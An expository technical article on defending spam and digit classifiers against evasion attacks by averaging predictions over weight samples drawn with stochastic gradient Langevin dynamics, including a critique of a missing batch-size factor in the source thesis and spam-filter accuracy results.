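# Defending classifiers by averaging over weights sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

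## Background: classifiers, altered inputs and Bayesian prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or images of handwritten digits into the ten numerals. It uses a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the formula fits a collection of labelled examples. The trained classifier is usually accurate on inputs that resemble the examples, but it can fail badly on an input that an adversary has altered, even when the change is too slight for a person to notice.

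Víctor Gallego, Roi Naveiro, David Ríos Insua and colleagues, a group centred on the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, have proposed a defence that averages a classifier's predictions over several sets of weights, each plausible given the training data. They obtain these sets by adding random noise to ordinary training, a technique known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, reported that two spam filters defended in this way were more accurate under attack than the undefended versions were on unaltered email.

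### Classifiers that output probabilities

Let $x$ be an input, written as a list of numbers (its features), $y$ a class and $\beta$ the weights. The defence needs a classifier that gives each class a probability, and that probability must be differentiable in the weights. Most modern classifiers have the form

$$p(y \mid x, \beta) = \mathrm{softmax}(f_\beta(x))_y, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

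The function $f_\beta$ turns the input into one score per class. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. A defender who considers all errors equally bad then picks the most probable class.

Logistic regression is the simplest case. With two classes, dividing the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^{s_1}$ gives $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are linear in the features, so is their difference, and the probability of spam becomes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, with one weight per feature and a constant $b$. A feed-forward neural network also ends with a softmax, but its $f_\beta$ alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

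Training lowers a loss, here $L(\beta, x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x, \beta)$, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a small probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score $s_j$ is $p_j - 1$ for the true class and $p_j$ for any other, and the chain rule then gives the derivative with respect to every weight in $f_\beta$. (The nonlinear function described above has a kink at zero, where software picks a value for the derivative.) Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly computes this gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short way against it. The chain rule also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which an attacker can use to alter the input.

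### Altering the input

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues distinguish poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, from evasion attacks, which alter inputs once the classifier is in use. The US standards institute, NIST, uses the same division in its taxonomy, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The Madrid group's defence addresses only evasion and assumes that the original training data has not been tampered with.

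The best-known evasion attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the attacker may move each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Close to $x$, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, and this sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the sign of the matching derivative. Hence

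$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\beta, x, y)\big).$$

Small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across features. In a linear model with $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst permitted input exactly, since the loss depends on $x$ only through a linear score. For a neural network, it only approximates this input, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that its inventors designed it to be fast rather than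 to produce the best possible attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it, with $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes, as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\beta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each step has size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back to the nearest permitted input. When the limit is $\varepsilon$ per feature, the projection clips each feature to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. PGD is a stronger test than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that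 such attacks might miss isolated inputs with higher loss.

Neither formula suits an email represented as a list of zeros and ones, one entry per dictionary word, because a step of size $\varepsilon$ would produce a list that doesn't correspond to any email. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) uses a discrete attack that inserts a "good word", one that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. In the basic version, the attacker changes at most one 0 to a 1. Adding word $i$ changes a logistic filter's score by $w_i$, so the best insertion is the absent word with the most negative weight. A message with score 1.5 has a spam probability of 0.82, and inserting one word of weight −2 lowers that to 0.38.

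### Adversarial training

The standard countermeasure is to train on altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\beta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker changes the input to reach the inner maximum, and the defender chooses weights that minimize it. In practice the defender runs PGD on each batch, computes the loss at the altered inputs and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. If the inner maximum is small everywhere, no permitted change can fool the classifier, whichever attack produces it. But the search for the maximum is never exhaustive for a neural network, so a small loss at the inputs PGD finds does not guarantee this.

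An earlier version, which requires less computation, averages the losses on clean inputs and their FGSM counterparts. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. This procedure still returns a point estimate, a single set of weights.

### Prior, posterior and predictive average

A Bayesian treats the weights as uncertain. Before seeing data, the defender describes that uncertainty by a prior distribution $p(\beta)$. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \beta) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \beta)$ is the probability that weights $\beta$ give to the labels in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior,

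$$p(\beta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \beta)\, p(\beta)}{p(\mathcal{D})},$$

a distribution that favours weights which fit the data and were not too implausible to begin with. Ordinary training looks for one good point: the weights that maximise the likelihood, or those that maximise the posterior.

The second choice amounts to regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty to the loss so that the weights do not fit accidents of the training set. Taking minus the logarithm of the posterior turns the product into a sum:

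$$-\log p(\beta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \sum_i L(\beta, x_i, y_i) \;-\; \log p(\beta) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The prior therefore acts as a penalty on the weights. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, then $-\log p(\beta)$ is the L2 penalty $\sum_j \beta_j^2 / 2\tau^2$ plus a constant. If each has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to $e^{-|\beta_j|/c}$, the penalty is the L1 penalty $\sum_j |\beta_j| / c$. A narrower prior gives a heavier penalty. L2 shrinks large weights most, whereas L1 tends to push many weights to exactly zero.

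Adversarial training does something similar to a linear model. With the classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, the worst permitted input to a logistic regression has the loss

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|}\big),$$

so the L1 sum appears again, this time inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out the difference this makes. An ordinary L1 penalty never switches off, but here the extra term stops mattering for examples that the model already classifies with a wide margin. Training on attacked data can thus regularise a classifier without any averaging at all.

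A fully Bayesian prediction does not choose one point. It weights the prediction of every possible $\beta$ by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \beta)\, p(\beta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\beta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \beta_k).$$

The integral is the predictive distribution. Nobody can solve it exactly for a neural network, so Gallego Alcalá replaces it with the mean on the right, called the predictive average. SGLD supplies the posterior samples $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$, each a full set of weights drawn at least approximately from the posterior. If the samples are independent, the typical error of the predictive average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

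Bayesian prediction averages the samples' probabilities, which gives a different answer from averaging their weights. Suppose two posterior samples of a logistic spam filter give an email scores of 4 and 0. Their spam probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.74. Averaging the weights first would give a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Disagreement between samples pulls the predictive average towards 0.5, and a point estimate cannot reflect this disagreement because it uses only one set of weights.

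### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss, which can't be computed without the weights. Rios Insua and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An attacker without the weights can still train a substitute model, compute an altered input against the substitute, and try that input on the real target. This is called a transferred attack, and it often works because models trained on the same task learn similar functions.

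In the digit experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM inputs computed against itself and 19.6% of those computed against the original network. This small gap is unexpected, because a direct attack should normally do at least as much harm as a transferred one. The most likely cause is that a single gradient step was a poor way to attack the adversarially trained network, in which case 17.9% understates the error rate a better direct attack would have produced.

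Averaging adds another possibility. An attacker might compute the altered input against one posterior sample, or against a separately trained point estimate, and then present it to the predictive average. That is a transferred attack even if the attacker knows the chosen weights perfectly. An attack on the average uses the gradient of the averaged prediction itself:

$$\nabla_x \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p(y \mid x, \beta_k) = \sum_k \frac{p(y \mid x, \beta_k)}{\sum_j p(y \mid x, \beta_j)}\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x, \beta_k).$$

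Attacking the prediction averaged over $K$ weight samples takes about $K$ times as much computation as attacking one model. The attack concentrates on the samples that the attacker has not yet fooled, which still give the true class a high probability.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM inputs aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on inputs aimed at one member. Averaging several good classifiers is therefore not enough by itself to protect against such attacks. However, the twelve networks were independently trained point estimates rather than posterior samples, so the result does not show whether averaging over SGLD samples would help.

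### Adversarial risk analysis

The Madrid group came to the subject through a disagreement with game theory. The 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues, which founded the study of adversarial classification, has three steps. The defender builds the best classifier for clean data, the attacker finds the minimum-cost change that flips its decision, and the defender builds the best classifier against that change. The first step requires no knowledge of the attacker, but the second assumes that the attacker knows the classifier in full, and the third assumes that the defender knows everything about the attacker. Game theorists use the term "common knowledge" for the assumption that each side knows the other's parameters. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) rejects this assumption for security work because the participants there try to conceal this information.

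The group's replacement, adversarial risk analysis (ARA), advises only one side, here the defender, and treats the opponent's choice as a random variable. Naveiro and colleagues derive its distribution by putting the defender in the attacker's place. If we ignore the cost of an attack, and a spammer gains 1 when a message gets through and 0 when the filter stops it, the spammer will choose the altered message $x'$ that seems least likely to be stopped. The defender does not know the spammer's estimates of how likely each message is to be stopped, so she draws them at random from a distribution centred on her own estimates, solves the spammer's problem for each draw, and counts how often the original $x$ turns into each $x'$. The frequencies estimate $p(x' \mid x)$, the attacker model. Under common knowledge, all the probability would fall on a single $x'$, giving Dalvi's solution as a special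 case.

The method still involves guesswork, because the spammer's estimates depend on what the spammer believes about the defender, who is also reasoning about the spammer. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress at the level where no more information is available. Their objection to common knowledge is also more convincing as a claim about how real spammers behave than as a guide to testing. A defender can reasonably doubt that any real attacker has her weights and still want to know what would happen if one did. The group itself tested its spam filter against a worst-case attacker who knows the true probability that a message will be stopped.

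The other difficulty is computation. In this first form of ARA, the defender has to consider every original that each incoming message might have come from. With a dictionary of $n$ words and no limit on the changes, there are $2^n$ possible originals, and for images listing them all is infeasible. Gallego Alcalá therefore accounts for attacks during training instead. The defender draws altered inputs from the attacker model where possible, fits the weights to a mixture of clean and attacked data, and classifies new inputs with the predictive average.

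## How the posterior samples are drawn and averaged

*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced SGLD, the noisy form of stochastic gradient descent that supplies the posterior samples. If the noise has the right size, the weights keep moving, and in the long run they spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The defender can save the weights at several points in one run, or from several runs.

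### From gradient descent to SGLD

Minimising the regularised loss is the same as climbing the log posterior. With $N$ training examples, the gradient to follow is

$$g(\beta) = \nabla \log p(\beta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \beta),$$

where $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the weights. Computing $g$ takes a pass through the whole dataset, so stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch $B$ of $n$ examples instead. (From here on, $n$ is the batch size.) On average, the sum over a batch is only $n/N$ of the sum over all the data, and a factor of $N/n$ restores the balance:

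$$\hat g(\beta) = \nabla \log p(\beta) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \beta).$$

With 10,000 emails and batches of 100, each email in a batch is weighted by a factor of 100. The prior needs no such factor because every step includes all of it. The estimate $\hat g$ is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible batches equals $g$.

Repeating the step $\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta\,\hat g(\beta)$ with a shrinking step size $\eta$ leads to a peak of the posterior, which is a point estimate. SGLD adds one term:

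$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta_t\, \hat g(\beta_t) + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\eta_t I).$$

Each weight receives independent noise with variance $2\eta_t$. Welling and Teh write the same update with a step size of $2\eta_t$, so they multiply the gradient by half the step size, and the noise variance equals the step size.

A model with one weight shows why the noise must have this variance. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The gradient of its logarithm is $-(\beta - m)/s^2$, and with the exact gradient the update becomes

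$$\beta_{t+1} - m = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{s^2}\Big)(\beta_t - m) + \xi_t.$$

The gradient pulls the weight towards the mean by a fixed fraction of the distance, and the noise pushes it away again. The spread of $\beta$ stops changing when its variance $V$ satisfies $V = (1 - \eta/s^2)^2\, V + 2\eta$, which gives

$$V = \frac{s^2}{1 - \eta/(2s^2)}.$$

As $\eta$ shrinks, $V$ approaches the correct value $s^2$. It is about 5% too large at $\eta = s^2/10$ and about 0.5% too large at $\eta = s^2/100$. Without noise $V$ would be zero, and doubling the noise variance would double $V$. The amount of noise determines which distribution the weights are sampled from, so the defender cannot tune it for convenience.

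For a logistic spam filter the whole update fits on one line. Code spam as $y = 1$ and legitimate mail as $y = -1$, and append a constant 1 to each input so that $\beta$ includes the constant $b$. With a Laplace prior of scale 1, the update is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta\Big[-\mathrm{sign}(\beta) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in B} \sigma(-y_i\,\beta \cdot x_i)\, y_i x_i\Big] + \xi.$$

Each email adds $y_i x_i$ to the sum, multiplied by a factor that is close to 0 if the filter classifies the email correctly and confidently, and close to 1 if it confidently misclassifies it.

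Welling and Teh ran this update on a standard benchmark with 32,561 records and 123 features. They trained on a random 80% of the records in batches of 10 and repeated the run 50 times. Accuracy on the remaining records levelled off before the algorithm finished its first pass through the training data, but the joint probability of data and weights took up to ten passes to level off. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has begun sampling from the posterior.

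### Step sizes, burn-in and thinning

The one-weight example used the exact gradient. In practice the random choice of batch adds noise of its own, which has nothing to do with the posterior. Its contribution to each step has variance $\eta^2$ times the variance of $\hat g$, whereas the injected noise has variance $2\eta$. Halving the step size therefore cuts the batch noise by a factor of four and the injected noise by only two. Welling and Teh derive a threshold from this. If $\lambda$ is the largest variance, in any direction, of the gradients of single examples, the injected noise dominates when

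$$\frac{\eta N^2 \lambda}{2n} \ll 1.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, $n = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the step size has to be well below 0.00002 for the injected noise to dominate. Above that threshold, the algorithm behaves like ordinary stochastic training and moves toward a region of high posterior probability. The defender should discard the weights from this phase, known as burn-in, and start collecting samples once the noise dominates.

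The guarantee that SGLD samples the posterior assumes that the step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable rate:

$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty.$$

If the first sum were finite, the steps might shrink too quickly for the weights to reach the regions of high probability. The second condition limits the total batch noise. A schedule such as $\eta_t = a(b+t)^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ above 0.5 and at most 1, satisfies both. Shrinking steps also remove the excess variance that appeared in the one-weight example. Older Langevin samplers correct this excess by testing each proposed move and sometimes rejecting it, but the test requires computing the probability of the entire dataset. Welling and Teh omit the test because the share of rejected moves falls to zero as the step size does. They also mention the compromise of keeping the step size constant once it is small enough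 for rejections to be negligible.

Because the steps are small, consecutive sets of weights barely differ, and averaging the predictions of five of them would be little better than using one. Practitioners therefore often thin the sequence by storing only one set every several hundred or thousand steps. Welling and Teh estimate that the weights need on the order of $N/n$ steps to cross the posterior, or roughly one pass through the data, and they concede that this makes the method no "silver bullet". When the step size is still falling, later sets also resemble their neighbours more than earlier ones do, so Welling and Teh weight each set by its step size when averaging.

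The clearest demonstration in "Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics" has only two parameters and 100 data points, with a posterior that has two separate peaks. The sampler made 10,000 passes through the data in batches of one, a million updates in total, while the step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples reproduced both peaks accurately. The same check isn't possible for a neural network, because its posterior has a great many peaks and no known exact shape. After only a few passes through the data, the sampled weights are probably better regarded as several good solutions than as fair draws from the posterior.

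### Training on simulated attacks

Algorithm 3.2 of Gallego Alcalá's thesis combines this sampler with simulated attacks. It takes a differentiable classifier $p(y \mid x, \beta)$ and an attacker model $p(x' \mid x)$, and maintains $K$ sets of weights, called particles. In each of $T$ iterations, it alters some training inputs and moves every particle by one SGLD step.

To alter an input with continuous features, such as an image, the algorithm uses a noisy version of the gradient sign attack:

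$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x_t, \beta)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, 2\varepsilon).$$

The minus sign appears because the log probability is the negative of the loss. Because of the noise, the same original input produces a different altered input each time. The defender can add more randomness by drawing $\varepsilon$ from a rescaled Beta distribution and the number of steps from a Poisson distribution, or by choosing at random between FGSM and another attack. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), an earlier paper by the group, also randomizes the step size and the number of steps.

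This randomness represents the defender's uncertainty about the attack. She trains the classifier before any attack, so she has to guess what an attacker would do. Training on a range of guesses may prepare the classifier better than training on one. Adversarial training with FGSM is the special case in which the attacker model puts all its probability on a single altered input.

The noise in this formula has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which exceeds the step $\varepsilon$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, each pixel moves 0.01 in the harmful direction and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. The image would look covered in random speckle. The harmful step still matters because its effects add up across pixels, while the effects of the noise partly cancel. In a linear model with 784 pixels and weights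 of equal size $m$, the harmful step shifts the score by $7.84m$ and the noise shifts it by about $4m$ in a typical draw. But the formula lacks PGD's projection, so a defender who followed it exactly would train on a mixture of adversarial and random distortion.

The next step mixes clean and attacked inputs in equal numbers. Gallego Alcalá gives this 1:1 ratio in the text, although the pseudocode draws every input from the attacker model. A defender could build each batch from $n/2$ clean examples and $n/2$ attacked ones. An attacked example keeps its true label, so spam with a few innocent words inserted is still labeled spam.

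Each particle then takes an SGLD step with its own random noise. Equation 3.15 of the thesis gives the update:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\beta\big(\log p(y \mid x, \beta) + \log p(\beta)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, 2\eta I).$$

The particles do not interact, so the algorithm is equivalent to $K$ separate training runs. After $T$ rounds, it returns each particle's final position. Each run supplies only one posterior sample, so the samples need no thinning, but every run must complete its own burn-in. The defender then classifies new inputs by averaging the $K$ particles' predictions.

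In Gallego Alcalá's account, the noise in the weights also represents an attacker's uncertainty. He argues that a realistic attacker does not know the defender's weights, and the $K$ particles represent that uncertainty. The defender also uses these particles for classification, and they fit the two roles imperfectly because their spread depends on her training data, while an attacker's uncertainty depends on what he has found out. Gallego Alcalá also says an attacker would not know the architecture, but all the particles share one. They best describe an attacker who has the training data and the classifier's design but not the random numbers used in training.

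For spam, Gallego Alcalá drops the noisy attack because word insertions are discrete, and keeps only the uncertainty over the weights, with $K = 5$.

There is also a question of what the particles sample. Gallego Alcalá argues that equation 3.15 draws from the posterior given a dataset of clean and attacked examples. This would be correct for a fixed dataset with a properly scaled gradient. However, the algorithm computes new altered inputs in every round, and the gradient attack depends on the current weights, so the dataset changes as the particles move. Suppose the attack always found the worst permitted input. The attacked examples would then contribute a factor of

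$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\beta, x_i + \delta, y_i)\Big)$$

to the density being sampled, in place of the usual likelihood. Multiplied by the prior, this can define a perfectly good distribution over weights, and one that favours robust classifiers. It is not a posterior in the strict sense, because the factor for a single example does not sum to one over the possible labels. With random, imperfect attacks, even this description is only approximate.

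### Computing cost

Storing $K$ posterior samples takes $K$ times the memory of a point estimate, and classifying an input takes $K$ forward passes, one through each set of weights. For a logistic filter with 54 words and a constant, five samples amount to 275 numbers. At four bytes per weight, a network with ten million weights takes up 40 megabytes, and five samples take up 200 megabytes. The forward passes can run in parallel, so the delay need not grow with enough hardware. The group's first form of ARA required much more computation, since there could be $2^{54}$ possible originals for each message with the same filter.

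Training takes most of the compute. If half of each batch consists of attacked inputs and each attack takes $J$ gradient steps, one update requires about $J/2 + 1$ times the computation of an ordinary one. With $J = 10$ the factor is 6, and using five particles raises it to 30. Adversarial training of a point estimate with the same attacks would already require 6 times the computation of ordinary training, so the remaining factor of 5 comes from averaging over five particles.

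A defender could reduce this computation by taking all the samples from one run. If burn-in takes ten passes through the data and she then stores one set of weights per pass, she has five samples after 14 passes, instead of the 50 passes needed for five separate runs. But one run may stay near a single peak of the posterior, in which case its samples disagree less than those from separate runs.

### The missing batch factor

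Equation 3.15 lacks the factor $N/n$. Gallego Alcalá writes that replacing the whole dataset with a single example or a batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, but the estimate is unbiased only after it is multiplied by $N/n$. He also leaves the factor out when he introduces SGLD earlier in the thesis. The weight update in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* also omits it and has no separate term for the prior.

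The consequences follow from taking the average over batches. If the update adds up the gradients in a batch, their expected sum is $n/N$ times the full sum, while the prior enters at full strength. With small steps, the particles therefore sample a density proportional to

$$p(\beta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, \beta)^{n/N}.$$

Here the likelihood is raised to the power $n/N$, where $n$ is the batch size and $N$ is the number of training examples, so all $N$ examples together count only as much as $n$ examples should. Gallego Alcalá trained his digit classifier on 50,000 images in batches of 32, which makes the power 0.00064. The particles would spread out as if the defender had seen only 32 images. Where the data dominate the prior and the posterior is roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation of each weight would be about 40 times too large, since $\sqrt{50{,}000/32} \approx 39.5$.

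Such a posterior is wider than the correct one, and the prior has more influence on its location. Its peak is the point estimate that ordinary training would find with a regularisation penalty $N/n$ times as heavy, which is about 1,560 times in the digit example. An experimenter who used this update could mistake the effect of heavy regularisation for a benefit of averaging.

Software usually averages the loss over a batch instead of summing it, which changes the correct amount of noise. Setting $\eta = \eta'/N$ in the SGLD update gives

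$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta'\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in B}\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \beta) + \frac{1}{N}\nabla \log p(\beta)\Big] + \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{2\eta'}{N} I\Big).$$

This is the same algorithm with a learning rate $\eta'$ of the size used in ordinary training. For $\eta' = 0.01$ and 50,000 images, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.0006. Equation 3.15 with $\eta = 0.01$ gives 0.14, more than 200 times as much. A layer that takes in 784 pixels typically starts training with weights of around 0.04, so a single step of Equation 3.15 would add noise more than three times as large as the weights.

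It is hard to see how a network could learn to read digits under those conditions. The experiments probably used less noise, or a much smaller learning rate for SGLD than the 0.01 that Gallego Alcalá reports for training the network. The 2020 paper names a public code repository, and that code and its settings determine what the experiments sampled, regardless of the printed equation. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) later published the work in *Statistical Science* as *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*. The omission weakens the claim that the classifier's predictions approximate the Bayesian predictive distribution, but it does not invalidate the accuracy figures, which were measured on whatever classifier the software produced.

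### Averaging at a threshold of one half

Even with a perfect sampler, averaging may leave the classifier's decisions unchanged. Suppose an attacker has altered a spam email, and five posterior samples of a logistic filter give it scores (logits) of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The corresponding probabilities of spam are 0.076, 0.182, 0.378, 0.622 and 0.818, which average 0.415. The mean score of −0.5 would give a probability of 0.378. Averaging the probabilities therefore makes the filter less confident in its mistake, but 0.415 is still below one half, so the email still reaches the inbox.

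The same thing happens whenever the posterior over a logistic regression's weights is symmetric about its mean. Let $\bar\beta$ be the mean, and let $\bar s = \bar\beta \cdot x$ be the score it gives to some input $x$. Because the score is linear in the weights, the scores under the posterior are symmetric about $\bar s$. They have the form $\bar s + u$, where $u$ and $-u$ have the same distribution. The predictive probability of spam is therefore

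$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\bar s + u)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\bar s + u) + \sigma(\bar s - u)\big].$$

Suppose $\bar s > 0$. Since $\sigma$ always increases and $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$,

$$\sigma(\bar s - u) > \sigma(-\bar s - u) = 1 - \sigma(\bar s + u).$$

The two terms inside the expectation then add up to more than 1 for every $u$, so the predictive probability exceeds one half. If $\bar s < 0$, the inequality reverses and the probability falls below one half, and if $\bar s = 0$, it equals one half. The full average therefore always gives the same decision as the single set of weights $\bar\beta$.

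The peak of the posterior, which ordinary training usually looks for, coincides here with the mean. The posterior of a logistic regression with a Gaussian or Laplace prior has a single peak, and in a symmetric distribution a single peak is at the mean. A defender with such a posterior could replace her $K$ samples with the regularised point estimate without changing how any email is classified.

Real posteriors are seldom exactly symmetric, but the posterior of a logistic regression is close to a Gaussian when there are many more examples than weights, so the result should hold for most inputs that are not very near the threshold. The result also concerns an average over the whole posterior, and five random draws from a symmetric distribution are rarely symmetric. If the scores of the email above followed a Gaussian with mean −0.5 and the same spread as the five samples, five independent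 draws would average more than one half roughly one time in five. This chance effect does not provide a defence, because it makes correct decisions near the threshold wrong just as it corrects wrong ones.

A different threshold can change the conclusion. A defender who considers missed spam worse than blocked mail might block any email with a spam probability above 0.4. She would then block this email if she used the average, 0.415, but not if she used the point estimate, 0.378. She would also block legitimate messages with the same average, so averaging here has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

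The proof does not apply to more than two classes. Suppose one posterior sample gives classes A, B and C the scores 0.1, 3 and −3, and another gives them 0.1, −3 and 3. The mean scores are 0.1, 0 and 0, which makes A the most probable class. But the average of the two predictions gives A a probability of 0.05, and B and C 0.47 each. Even with two classes, the result can fail for neural networks, because their scores are not linear in the weights. Suppose the input to a hidden unit is −1, 0 and 1 in three posterior samples, and the unit replaces negative numbers with zero. Its outputs are then 0, 0 and 1, which are not symmetric even though the inputs are. Averaging can therefore change a digit network's decisions, while it cannot change those of a logistic spam filter with a symmetric posterior. The argument does not guarantee that the changes will be improvements.

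### Skewed samples and shifted posteriors

If the posterior is skewed, a logistic filter can catch the attacked email by averaging probabilities instead of weights. Suppose all five weight samples gave the email a score of 3 before the attacker inserted a good word. Four samples give the word a weight of −2 and the fifth gives it −9, so the scores fall to 1, 1, 1, 1 and −6. Their mean is −0.4, so the mean weights give a spam probability of 0.401 and the filter lets the email through. Averaging the five probabilities gives 0.585, and the filter stops the email. The extreme sample has a limited effect on this average because a probability cannot fall below zero.

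This sort of skew is plausible for good words. If a word never appears in the training set's spam, the likelihood keeps rising as its weight becomes more negative, and only the prior limits the weight, so the posterior can have a long negative tail. To see what averaging adds, though, a defender should compare it with the point estimate she would otherwise have used. The peak of a skewed posterior lies away from the tail, perhaps near −2 in this example. A point estimate there would give the email a score of 1 and a spam probability of 0.731, which is also correct and more confident than the average. Skew can also do harm. With scores of −1, −1, −1, −1 and 6, the mean score is 0.4, which leads to the right decision, but the average probability is 0.415, which leads to the wrong one.

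The more dependable remedy is to move the posterior by training on spam with inserted good words, so that the filter learns that these words are poor evidence of legitimacy. If this training raises the weight of the inserted word from −2 to 0 in every sample, the original five scores become −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The average probability of spam rises from 0.415 to 0.742, and the filter stops the email. A point estimate with the same shift would also stop it, with a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.818, so the correction comes from the training data and averaging only reduces the confidence.

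A shift of this kind also raises the scores of legitimate messages that contain the same word. Each gains 2, so one that used to score −1 now scores 1 and goes to the spam folder unless training lowers other weights to compensate.

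## Spam filters: accuracy before and after the defence

The Madrid group's main test of the defence used the UCI Spam Data Set, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam. The group represented each email as a list of zeros and ones, one for each word in a 54-word dictionary. It trained classifiers on part of the collection, measured their accuracy on the rest, and repeated this for ten random splits, a procedure called repeated hold-out validation. Accuracy is the share of emails classified correctly, so a missed spam message and a blocked legitimate one count equally.

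### The two-word attack

In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, the spammer may change at most two of the 54 entries. He can insert good words, as in the group's earlier attack, or remove bad words, which are common in spam. He does not alter legitimate mail. He can leave a spam message unchanged, change one word (54 ways) or change two (1,431 ways), so he has at most 1,486 versions to choose from, few enough to try them all.

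The group's worst-case attacker knows the filter's spam probability for every message. For each candidate message, he averages the filter's probabilities over 40 random messages that differ from it in at most two words, then sends the candidate with the lowest average. This would be sensible if he expected the filter to allow for tampering. Against a filter that doesn't, the random draws only add noise to his ranking, and he may miss the best pair of words. If he simply sent the candidate with the lowest spam probability, he would do at least as much damage with a fortieth of the computation.

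Even so, the attack greatly reduced the accuracy of four undefended classifiers: logistic regression, a neural network, naive Bayes (which treats the words as independent within each class), and a random forest (which combines many decision trees).

| Undefended classifier | Accuracy on clean mail | Accuracy on attacked mail | Extra spam let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 | 30% |
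| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 | 63% |
| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 | 36% |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 | 72% |

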